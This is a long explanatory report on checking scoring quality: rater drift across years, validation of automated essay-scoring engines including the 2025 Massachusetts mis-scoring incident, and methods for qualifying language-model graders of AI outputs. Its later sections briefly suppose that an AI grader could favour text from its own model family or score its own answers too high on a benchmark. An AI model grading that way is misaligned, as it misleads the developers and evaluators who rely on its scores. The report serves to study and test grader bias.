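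One correction is to reweight the results so that each first-year score counts in proportion to its share of the original answers. For the hard question, papers that first scored 4 would count for 6% of the total instead of 25%, and the average change would return to zero. But Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable after reweighting.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested a better method, which Donoghue and Eckerly had proposed in 2024. It groups papers by their first score, then compares this year's scores in each group with the second scores that raters gave to double-scored papers in the first year. If the standard hasn't changed, papers with a first score of 4 should average 3.68 on a second reading in either year.

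Suppose the first-year programme double-scored 10% of its answers, and this year's raters really have become harsher. They score a balanced sample of 200 old papers:

| First score | Share of first-year answers | Average second score, first year | Average score, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 15.5% | 2.84 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 6% | 3.68 | 3.46 |

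The programme then combines the differences into one statistic:

E = Σ wₖ(yₖ − xₖ) ÷ √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here wₖ is the share of first-year answers with a first score of *k*, xₖ is their average second score, yₖ is this year's average for old papers with that first score, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The numerator is −0.15 points and the denominator is about 0.04, so E is about −3.7, which is strong evidence of a shift. Averaging the changes from the first scores would have given −0.29, about twice the real shift.

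The method works only if the programme kept second scores from the first year. Rhode Island had no double-scored essays in 2025, so it would have no baseline for checking its essay raters this way later.

Donoghue and Sgammato also examined ordinal measures, which use only the order of the scores. A *t*-test treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but the steps on a rubric may not be equal. They used Cliff's *d*, which pairs every score from this year with every score from the earlier year. Cliff's *d* is the share of pairs in which this year's score is higher, minus the share in which it is lower.

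The study simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, with samples of 50 to 1,000 papers. When the analysis ignored how the papers had been chosen, both Cliff's *d* and the *t*-test gave far too many false alarms on balanced samples. When it compared papers separately at each first score, both methods kept false alarms at around 2%, however the papers had been chosen. The best measure based on *t*-tests detected drift 79% of the time on average, and the best ordinal measure 78%. Comparing papers separately at each first score therefore matters much more than switching to ordinal measures. The study notes that its simulated scores were fairly symmetric, which may have favoured the *t*-test.

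NAEP selects some papers by proportional sampling and others by balanced sampling. If each design supplied 100 of the 200 papers for the hard question, and no rater had drifted, the old ±1.5 rule would stop scoring about 45% of the time instead of the intended 15%.

### How much standards move between years

Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, three researchers at the scoring contractor Measurement Incorporated, studied longer-term drift over three years of a multi-state testing programme, from 2016 to 2018. The company publicised their study, which appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 2019. The researchers compared raters' scores on validity papers with the reference scores, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters, responses and questions. They then estimated how changes in severity would have affected students' reported scores.

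Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. Essay scoring drifted in different directions on different traits, and the cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points.

A drift of 0.8 points is very small for an individual student, but it could matter for a trend. If a state's average rose by two points, that drift would account for 40% of the rise. Some changes also cancel out in the total, so a programme that reports essay traits separately could see larger false trends. Because the study relied on validity papers, it could detect a shared change only if the reference scores kept the same standard across the three years.

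NAEP offers little recent evidence on essays. NCES lists no cross-year results for writing after 2007. Students first took the writing test on computer in 2011, so scores from that year can't be compared with earlier ones. NCES withheld the 2017 results because of possible confounding factors.

Raters can change over time, so rehiring the same ones may not keep a programme's standard stable. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed raters of a national writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, and past data became less useful as the group's membership changed. Last year's severity estimates are therefore a poor substitute for having this year's raters score old essays.

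### Retraining, rescoring or adjusting the scale

When a programme finds a shift, senior staff should first reread the papers whose scores changed. If most are very short answers, for example, a clearer scoring note may solve the problem. NCES's *Scoring Monitoring* describes trainers working with subject specialists to find out whether the training needs to improve or particular raters need more help.

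Even if staff decide that last year's raters misread the rubric, this year's raters still have to follow last year's standard to keep scores comparable, unless the programme can rescore last year's papers. NAEP keeps its scoring records so that later raters can score a question as the original raters did.

Retraining corrects only the scores that raters give afterwards, so it works best early in the season. Suppose raters score 74,000 answers evenly over 20 days. If the programme finds the shift after two days, it can retrain everyone and rescore 7,400 answers, rather than having to rescore all 74,000 at the end. The programme should therefore put many of the old papers into the first few days and save some to check whether the retraining worked.

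If there is no time to rescore, the programme can adjust the scale by treating the question as a different one in each year. The answers still count towards students' scores, but they no longer link the two years. NCES may do this when students' response patterns on a question differ markedly between years. Donoghue and Sgammato note that in extreme cases a programme may have to drop the question from the second year.

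Either choice leaves fewer questions to link the years. If the test has only one essay, the link may depend entirely on multiple-choice questions, and a real change in students' writing would then not show in the trend. A programme should therefore have this year's raters rescore old papers before it separates or drops a question. If the new scores match the old ones, the difference probably comes from the students, and removing the link would hide it.

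## Checking automated essay-scoring engines

A scoring engine doesn't get tired, but one engine can score most of a state's essays. If it scores slightly too harshly, it can affect most students, whereas a human rater with the same fault would affect a few hundred. Testing programmes check engines much as they check raters, by testing them before live scoring and comparing their scores with human scores during it.

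### How an engine learns to score

Rhode Island uses Measurement Incorporated's engine, Project Essay Grade (PEG). The company aimed to collect 2,000 human-scored essays from a trial of each writing question, with at least 200 at each score point. It trained the engine on about 85% of the essays and tested it on the other 15%.

PEG turns each essay into about 850 measurements. Some are simple, such as the number of words or spelling mistakes, while others are meant to capture style or smooth transitions. Hundreds of algorithms then search for the combinations of measurements that best predict the human scores. This usually produces about 100 candidate models, and the software combines the best of them. Each trait of each question has its own model.

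The engine is trained to reproduce the scores people gave its training essays, including their mistakes. If they gave too much credit for length, so will the engine, and its scores will still agree closely with theirs. The Rhode Island Department of Education argues that having a separate model for each question and trait makes the engine reasonably hard to trick, but if every model rewards length, padding will work on every question. A programme could check for this by adding irrelevant sentences to essays the engine has already scored and seeing whether the scores rise.

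### The criteria for live use

Rhode Island used a model only if it met three criteria on the essays kept for testing:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| QWK between engine and human scores | At least 0.65 |
| Human–human QWK minus engine–human QWK | Less than 0.10 |
| SMD between human and engine scores, in either direction | Less than 0.15 |

The criteria follow *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012) by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, which set a slightly higher minimum QWK of 0.70. The comparison with human–human QWK matters most on questions that raters score consistently. On one grade 7 trait, two raters had a QWK of 0.96, so the engine needed more than 0.86.

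The state lists 20 models that passed, covering two traits on each of ten questions. These four show the range:

| Model | Engine–human QWK | Human–human QWK | Drop in QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, language conventions | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Grade 7, idea development, second question | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Grade 8, idea development, first question | 0.92 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
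| Grade 8, idea development, second question | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Ten of the 20 models agreed with raters more closely than raters agreed with each other. The model for the second grade 8 question barely passed. Its test used 290 essays, so the true drop in QWK could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.14, and the model might have failed on another sample.

All 20 standardised mean differences are positive. The state subtracts the engine's average from the human average, so the engine seems to have scored essays slightly lower than the raters did on every trait, unless the table leaves out minus signs. The typical difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, but it applied to most of the state's essays, and errors in the same direction accumulate when a programme adds up a student's scores.

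The state also compared engine and human scores within each student group that had at least ten essays. It flagged an SMD of 0.125 or more if the difference was also statistically significant. With ten essays and a QWK of about 0.8, the difference would have to reach roughly 0.45 standard deviations to be significant, even before the state's correction for multiple comparisons. The lack of a flag is therefore very weak evidence that the engine scores a small group fairly.

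### Allowing for errors in the human scores

An engine's agreement with raters depends on the raters' accuracy as well as its own. PRMSE, which stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error, allows for this. It estimates how well the engine predicts the average score that an essay would get from a very large number of raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (*G* − *E*) ÷ (*V* − *E*)

*G* is the mean squared gap between the engine's scores and one rater's scores, and *V* is the variance of the rater's scores. *E* is the variance of the raters' random errors, which is half the mean squared gap between two raters. PRMSE is 1 for a perfect engine and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average score.

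Suppose an engine gives the deserved score to 80% of essays and is a point off on the rest. The deserved scores have a variance of 1. A programme compares the engine with careful raters, who are right 75% of the time, and with careless ones, who are right 50% of the time. All their errors are one point, in either direction, and unrelated to the engine's:

| | Careful raters | Careless raters |
|---|---|---|
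| Raters' error variance (*E*) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Variance of a rater's scores (*V*) | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Mean squared gap between engine and rater (*G*) | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Engine–human QWK | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Human–human QWK | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PRMSE | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The engine is the same in both columns. Its QWK is lower with the careless raters, but it exceeds human–human agreement by a wider margin, so poor raters make that criterion easier to pass. Loukina and colleagues (2020) showed in *Using PRMSE to Evaluate Automated Scoring Systems in the Presence of Label Noise* that the quality of human scores strongly affects the usual measures, and recommended PRMSE for this reason.

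Rhode Island's criteria don't include PRMSE, but its figures allow a rough estimate for two models that met the criteria. If each human score came from one rater, and the engine's scores were about as spread out as the raters', PRMSE is about 0.92 for idea development on the first grade 8 question and only 0.67 on the second.

PRMSE corrects only for random errors. If all the raters reward length, it treats the inflated scores as correct. It also requires two human scores for at least some essays.

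### Comparing the engine with people during live scoring

An engine can pass its test and still go wrong later, because students write differently from those in the trial or because the software fails. Whether a programme notices depends on which essays people also read:

| Design | Essays with independent engine and human scores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | All | Mistakes that the engine shares with raters |
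| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | 10% | Rare faults, if staff look only at averages |
| Texas, 2024 | A random 10%, plus unusual and low-confidence answers | Rare faults, if staff look only at averages |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | None, according to the state | Any mistake on an essay that the engine scores confidently |

The Massachusetts designs come from Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide by the state's education department.

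In Texas, Cambium Assessment's engine scores every answer. People then score some of the answers without seeing the engine's score, and their score becomes final. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that people gave the final score to 28.2% of the nearly 9.7 million answers on the state's reading and writing tests. Every question met the state's criteria on a random sample of answers.

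The engine did poorly on the answers it had marked as low-confidence. This is a good sign, because it means the software sent people the answers that most needed human scoring. Suppose an engine is 80% accurate on the 90% of essays it is confident about and 50% accurate on the rest. If people score the rest with 70% accuracy, overall accuracy rises from 77% to 79%.

The random sample is still necessary. In this example, a programme that compared engine and human scores only on low-confidence essays would badly underestimate how well the engine matches human scores, and would learn nothing about the other 90% of essays. In Rhode Island, low-confidence essays are those that fall between two score points, so the engine could still give an unusual essay, such as a poem, the wrong score with high confidence.

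Rhode Island's engine scored its low-confidence essays before experts did, so the state could presumably have kept both scores. But the state says its design produced no paired human and machine scores. It therefore had good evidence of the engine's performance on trial essays, but no direct measure of how well the engine scored live ones.

Texas also retrained its engine during the 2024 season on the randomly sampled answers and then had it rescore everything. This helps the engine adapt to how students are writing that year. But if that year's raters have become harsher, the engine will learn their harsher standard, and agreement between the engine and the raters will stay high. To check for this, the programme could have both the raters and the retrained engine score papers from an earlier year.

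Any new version of an engine needs to pass the original tests. When the testing company ACT developed a new version of its engine in 2025, it repeated the earlier validation studies (ACT, 2026).

### The Massachusetts error of 2025

In mid-July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that three students' scores didn't match their essays. Two scores were off by one and two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the district's assistant superintendent thought it deserved a 6. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state then found about 1,400 mis-scored essays out of 750,000. The state blamed a temporary technical issue and said it was resolved in early August, before families usually receive their reports. The contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored.

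The state said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

The teacher found the error early. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave districts from 6 to 11 August to report discrepancies. Schools already had some results in July, when they could see a portion of their students' essays, according to Cognia's *Using Early Release Data Files* (2025).

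Human second readings should have caught the problem first. A random 10% sample would have included about 140 of the 1,400 mis-scored essays. These would have lowered exact agreement across 75,000 pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in the averages. But a 0 from the engine and a 6 from a person is hard to miss if someone checks each large gap. Even if only 100 of the mis-scored essays had such gaps, a random 10% sample would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing them all.

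It is unclear whether the state had such a sample. Massachusetts says people gave a second reading to 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. Rhode Island, which used the same tests, says its hybrid design yielded no pairs of human and machine scores. The 10% in Massachusetts may have been the essays that the engine scored with low confidence, rather than a random sample. If so, nobody would have routinely read the essays that the engine scored wrongly but confidently. Alternatively, people may have read some of the mis-scored essays, but nobody followed up on the differences between their scores and the engine's.

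Validity papers would have been less reliable here. Unlike a human rater, an engine whose software hasn't changed should give the same paper exactly the same score every time, so a single changed score is enough to reveal a fault. But if the fault affected about one essay in 540 at random, 100 validity papers would have had only a 17% chance of including an affected essay.

A cheaper check would be to have a person read every long essay that gets a zero. Under Rhode Island's rules, if the software finds that an essay's text is missing, it automatically records the essay as blank and doesn't send it to a person, so a fault that loses the text could turn a good essay into a zero. Massachusetts hasn't said whether this happened. A programme could also guard against it by comparing the length of each submitted essay with the length of the text that reached the engine.

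### Requests for rescoring in Texas

Texas school districts can also challenge scores, and they are doing it much more often. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 64,489 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in 2024. People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one in five.

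This is weak evidence against the engine. People had given 42% of the scores that went up, although they score only about a quarter of the answers, and the engine had given the other 58%. But this doesn't show that the engine is more accurate than people, because people get the answers that are hardest for the engine.

Districts also choose which tests to challenge. They pay $50 for each one if the score doesn't change, so they have good reason to pick essays that seem to be scored too low. Results vary widely. Scores rose on 34% of more than 5,100 tests from Dallas, while KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that only three of 60 tests from Northside, in San Antonio, reached a higher performance level. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against district leaders in a dispute over automated scoring despite high rates of raised scores, according to the Longview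 News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

In 2026, the state also began automatically rescoring essays on tests that were one point below the next performance level. Like the rule Hill tested in Pennsylvania for essays just below the pass mark, this makes results more lenient overall. Rescoring only these essays can't show how accurate the engine is. To measure that, the state would have to re-read a random sample from both sides of the boundary.

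The Texas Education Agency says that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Some of the money saved by automated scoring could pay for human checks. Districts pay $50 for an unsuccessful rescoring request, and at that price $1 million would buy 20,000 more readings.

### Decisions by states and by Ofqual

American states are still expanding automated scoring. New Jersey awarded Cambium a two-year, $58.7 million contract for new tests on which software scores about 75% of essay responses, according to a newsletter from the company ClassCloud. In Massachusetts, people still score answers of one or two paragraphs, but the state's education department (DESE) is evaluating whether software could.

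In England, letting software alone decide a mark would break the regulator's rules, as Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirmed in January 2026. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, points to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgements. An engine would therefore not qualify as an assessor even if it met every statistical criterion.

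Ofqual's chief regulator told MPs that AI could help check human marking by detecting unexpected patterns in examiners' marks, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He opposed letting it mark alone because it makes mistakes and its marks are hard to challenge. The trade body eAA counters that human examiners are inconsistent too, which is why exam boards rely on double marking and monitoring. The comparison is fair, but it supports automated marking only where an exam board monitors the software as closely as it monitors examiners.

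### Why generative models need more evidence

Texas officials stress that their engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. This difference affects how much evidence a programme needs to support its scores, according to *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares human raters, engines built on known features and generative models, and concludes that generative models need more evidence than feature-based engines do.

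An engine like PEG is more transparent than a generative model because experts can examine its list of measurements and check whether each relates to good writing. If word count has too much influence, they can remove it or limit its weight. A generative model has no such list. It can produce an explanation for its score, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at that score.

The other main concern is consistency. A generative model may give the same essay a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, so a programme has to score the same essays repeatedly to measure how much the scores vary. A single comparison with human scores would not separate this variation from the model's other errors.

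The difference in transparency is easy to exaggerate. Nobody can fully follow how a combination of models uses 850 measurements to score an essay, and an engine with sensible features may not weigh them sensibly. Casabianca and colleagues' argument still seems right, because a feature-based engine at least lets experts see what goes into a score. With a generative model, they have to infer more from the scores, for example by changing one aspect of an essay at a time and checking whether the score changes as it should under the rubric.

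## Qualifying a language model to grade AI outputs

AI developers often use model graders (many AI papers call them LLM judges), which are general language models that score text using a rubric in the prompt. The text is usually the output of another AI system, such as a summary, a medical answer or a spreadsheet. Having people score every output would take too long and cost too much. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess one output, which cost about $86 in wages. Developers also use graders to choose between outputs. In the same study, GPT-5 picked the best of four attempts at a task.

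Unlike a scoring engine, which learns from human scores, a model grader may have only the rubric to work from. Casabianca and colleagues note in their paper on generative scoring that nothing explicitly connects such a grader's scores to human ones unless developers fine-tune it on human ratings. A model grader therefore needs a qualification test at least as much as a new human rater does, and the test has to measure its severity as well as its agreement with people.

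### Correcting the human scores

A qualification test needs reliable reference scores, but human scores of AI outputs are often less reliable than those on state tests. Developers may hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. The pools of annotators can be small, so one harsh annotator can affect a large share of the scores.

Suppose two raters, H and J, divide up 100 outputs from each of two AI systems and score them on a seven-point scale. System X's outputs deserve 5.3 on average and system Y's deserve 5.0. H is accurate on average, but J is a point too severe, and J scores 80 of X's outputs and 20 of Y's. The average human score is then 4.5 for X and 4.8 for Y, so the weaker system appears better. An accurate automated grader would seem 0.8 points too generous to X but 0.2 points too generous to Y, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it favours X.

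The developer can correct for J's severity with the Rasch model, provided both raters have scored some of the same outputs. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to scores that 15 trained raters gave news summaries for OpenAI. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, human writers, and a simple method that copied the first three sentences of each article.

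The raters often disagreed. On summaries that at least two people had scored, QWK ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Even on factual accuracy, the raters' scores differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time. QWK was low partly because most raters gave many 7s.

The model T5 had the highest average score before the correction, but two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of it afterwards. One of those two had received scores from a harsh rater who overused the middle of the scale.

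The new ranking may not be right either. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so much of the effect of rater severity on the comparison between systems should already have cancelled out. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each system, because they could not estimate one model for all the systems. Separate fits may not put the systems on the same scale, so some of the change in ranking could come from the method. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and it shows that a ranking can depend on how the analyst accounts for differences between raters.

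A developer collecting new scores can avoid much of this problem by giving every rater the same mix of systems, hiding which system produced each output, and having two people score each one. The developer can then use the Rasch model to correct for the remaining differences.

### A qualification procedure

The developer should collect outputs from every system that the grader will score, including good ones, bad ones and some that look good but contain serious errors. After people have scored them, the developer divides them into three sets. The first is for writing the prompt and choosing its examples, which serve the same purpose as anchor papers. The second is for calibration, which means adjusting the grader's scores to match the human scale. The third is the qualification set, which nobody uses until the grader is ready to be tested.

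Keeping the qualification set separate matters because developers can easily try many prompts. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 100 outputs, and each version would match the reference score 80% of the time in the long run. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will match on about 87% by luck. Different prompts for the same model probably make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the best prompt's score will still be too high. If a grader fails the qualification test and the developer changes the prompt, the next attempt needs new outputs, just as a rater who fails gets a second set of papers.

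Before seeing the grader's results, the developer sets a passing standard based on how well people agree on the same outputs. The criteria for Rhode Island's essay engine are a reasonable starting point. They require the engine's QWK to be less than 0.10 below the QWK between people, and its SMD to be between −0.15 and 0.15. But the standard also needs a fixed minimum. People's agreement on the coherence of OpenAI's summaries was only 0.31, so the relative rule alone would pass a grader with a QWK of 0.22. When people agree so little, the developer should improve the rubric or the raters' training before testing any grader.

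Developers should also compare the grader with one person at a time. They sometimes compare it with the average of several people but compare each person with only one other person, which can make the grader look more accurate than people when it is just as accurate as they are. Suppose real differences in quality and each rater's random errors have the same variance. Two raters' scores will then correlate at 0.50, but a grader exactly as accurate as one rater will correlate at 0.61 with the average of three, because averaging removes some of the human error.

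The report on the test should give the grader's average signed difference from the human scores overall, at each score level and for each AI system. If a grader takes half a point off every output, fewer outputs will reach any fixed pass mark, but the ranking of systems stays the same. The ranking can change if the grader takes half a point off only one system's outputs, which could happen if it prefers text written by its own model family.

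Checking each system separately takes many human scores. Suppose the differences between grader and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader is 0.3 points harsher on one system than on another. With 140 outputs from each system, a two-sided test at the 5% significance level has about a 71% chance of detecting this bias. At GDPval's $86 per assessment, having two experts score all 280 outputs would cost about $48,000. That may be worthwhile for a grader that will score hundreds of thousands of outputs, but a small project may be able to detect only large biases.

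A grader's passing result applies only to the model version, prompt, rubric and settings used in the test. Casabianca and colleagues recommend documenting the choice of model and the decisions about prompting and fine-tuning, so that others can see what was tested.

### Twelve models with similar correlations

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered audit of essay grading, shows most clearly why severity needs to be reported. In the audit, 12 models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each essay at least three times, and the study cost about $460 in model fees.

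The Portuguese essays have scores from 0 to 1,000, made up of five traits worth 200 points each. The following table shows five of the models:

| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores | QWK | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 |
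| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 |

Across the 12 models, correlations ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, while severity differed by up to 219 points. A developer who chose by highest correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, although its typical error (the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight) was 51 points larger than Nova 2 Lite's.

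None of the models came close to the minimum QWK of 0.65 that Rhode Island required of its engine. But some of the disagreement probably comes from the human scores, which evaluators on essay-correction websites gave to practice essays. The corpus does not include the evaluators' identities or the number who scored each essay. If the evaluators were lenient as a group, the models would look harsher than they are, but the 219-point spread between models would stay the same.

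The English essays allow a better comparison because two trained raters scored each one. The raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

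Paraphrasing the English rubric also changed the models' order of severity, while paraphrasing the Portuguese one left it nearly the same. A developer who edits a grader's prompt should therefore test the grader again, even if the edit wasn't meant to change the standard.

The study has one author and has not yet been peer reviewed. He fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data, but the evidence for this comes from his own records. He limited the length of the models' replies, so they couldn't write out their reasoning before giving a score. Graders that can do so may behave differently.

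### A small calibration example

When a grader is consistently harsh, the developer can adjust its scores. Suppose people and a grader score six outputs out of 100, and an output needs 65 to pass:

| Output | Human reference score | Grader's score | After adding 17 | After multiplying by 1.5 and subtracting 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 34 | 51 | 44 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 67 | 68 |
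| 4 | 70 | 46 | 63 | 62 |
| 5 | 80 | 62 | 79 | 86 |
| 6 | 90 | 58 | 75 | 80 |
| Average | 65 | 48 | 65 | 65 |
| Typical error | | 19.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Wrong pass or fail decisions | | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The grader's average is 17 points too low, so the simplest correction adds 17 to every score. This halves the typical error, but weak outputs now score too high and the best one scores too low, because the grader's scores span too narrow a range. The last column uses the straight line that best predicts the human scores from the grader's, which spreads the scores out as well as raising them.

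Neither correction gets outputs 3 and 4 right. The grader ranks them in the wrong order, so under any adjustment that preserves its ranking, output 4 will fail whenever output 3 fails. The grader's correlation with the human scores is 0.88 before and after each correction.

Six outputs are far too few in practice. The correction of 17 points has a standard error of about 4, which would fall to about 1 with 100 similar outputs. The developer also has to measure the remaining error on the qualification set, because a line fitted to these six outputs will have smaller errors on them than on new ones.

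Sunkavalli tested the same kinds of correction on essays that he had not used to calculate them. These tests were not part of his original plan, so he treats them as exploratory. Averaged over the 12 models, the typical error changed as follows:

| Correction | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Fixed number of points, from 10 human-scored essays | 167 |
| Fixed number of points, from 30 essays | 162 |
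| Fixed number of points, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Straight line, from 100 essays | 154 |

Ten essays therefore provided about three quarters of the improvement that 100 did. After that, most of the error came from disagreements about individual essays, which calibration can't remove.

Those disagreements matter most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adding a fixed number of points to its scores, based on 100 human-scored essays, cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%. The total error rate of 26% is still far too high for a grader that makes decisions alone, even allowing for errors in the human scores. A developer could have people check outputs near the pass mark, or use the grader only to compare averages over many outputs.

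A fixed correction can also fail if a grader is harsher on good work than on weak work. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this difference is regression to the mean. When Sunkavalli grouped essays by one English rater's scores and checked the models against the other's, he found the same pattern in two sets of essays, no such pattern in a third, and the opposite in a fourth. Developers therefore have to check how severity varies with quality on their own material.

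Averaging repeated calls barely improves accuracy. One call gave fairly stable scores for nine of the models, and the other three needed two. The variance between calls on the same essay was 1,877 on average, so averaging three calls leaves about 626, a small part of the mean squared error of about 36,500 (191²). Unlimited calls would therefore reduce the typical error only from 191 to about 189 points.

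### From student essays to AI outputs

These results come from student essays. The calibration example applies to any text, as does the fact that a correlation doesn't measure severity, but a model's severity on essays is much less likely to carry over to AI outputs. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five trait scores on the same essays, some models became much harsher and others more lenient. If changing the form of the rubric can change a model's severity, a correction worked out on essays is a poor guide to a grader's severity on summaries or medical answers.

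Models are not always harsher or more lenient than people. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that a model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English language arts assessment.

Severity may also change with a model's general ability. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had models rate social media comments for hate speech and placed them on a scale calibrated with human ratings. Among 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to call a comment hateful only when the evidence was stronger (correlation 0.52). A developer who replaces a grader with a more capable model therefore can't assume the standard will stay the same.

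The same study shows how high agreement can hide a faulty scale. Nine models agreed well on how violent comments were, with a reliability coefficient of 0.76. But a Rasch analysis showed that the steps between the five answers were out of order, so some answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. The developer could merge neighbouring score points and retest the grader. People wrote these comments, so the finding is a reason to check the scale on AI outputs rather than evidence that it fails there.

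For AI outputs themselves, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 models with eight people on 1,600 news summaries written by 16 automatic systems. They used Rasch models to estimate the quality of each summary, first from the human scores and then from the models' scores. The results depended heavily on which people they used:

| People | Models | Rank correlation between the quality estimates |
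|---|---|---|
| Three experts and five crowd workers | All 17 | 0.37 |
| Three experts and five crowd workers | The seven largest | 0.41 |
| Three experts only | The seven largest | 0.69 |

Dropping the smaller models made little difference, but dropping the crowd workers made a large difference. A developer with only crowd workers' scores might reject a grader that agrees fairly well with experts.

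The models and people also had trouble with different summaries. Cong and colleagues measured how far each score was from the Rasch model's prediction, and called a judgement hard if these gaps were larger than usual. Of the judgements about whether a summary was consistent with the facts in the article, 75% were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. A grader therefore needs to qualify on each criterion separately, since good results on coherence could hide poor checking of facts.

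When one grader scores several criteria, scoring each in a separate call may also reduce halo. In Sunkavalli's essay study, doing this roughly halved the halo in six cheaper models, although he found no good evidence that models show more halo than trained raters.

The summary study has two limits. Its models had at most 14 billion parameters, so large commercial graders may do better. The researchers also set average severity to zero separately for the people and the models, which removes any overall difference in severity between the groups. The study therefore can't show whether the models were harsher than the people, and a developer still has to measure this directly.

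### How developers have tested benchmark graders

Developers of open-ended benchmarks usually report how often a grader agrees with experts. The figures mean little without the agreement between experts:

| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Grader–expert agreement | Expert–expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether a medical answer meets set criteria | About the same as between doctors | No figure in The Decoder's report |
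| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 66% | 71% |
| MKA | Whether a piece of work meets a specific criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested. If it scored its own answers too high but scored all the others accurately, its overall agreement with doctors could still be high.

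On GDPval, the grader's agreement rate is 66% and the experts' is 71%. If there were no ties and both choices were equally likely, guessing would give 50%. The grader would then be 16 points above chance and the experts 21, so the grader would achieve about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. Dividing 66 by 71 gives a higher figure, 93%, because it includes the agreement expected from guessing.

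The newest of the three is Google DeepMind's MKA, a set of 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, charts and other visual material. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded one output for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model produced it. The automated grader, GPT-6 Luna, could inspect the finished files and run code on them, but did not see the files the task was based on. Each criterion states the value or property to look for, which probably explains why agreement is so much higher than on GDPval or on essays.

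The researchers say the grader agrees with an expert 96.4% as often as two experts agree with each other. However, it disagrees with an expert on 3.8% of judgements, which is 19 times the 0.2% rate between two experts. The study left out the less important criteria and some of the easy passes, so the grader's disagreement rate may differ on the full benchmark.

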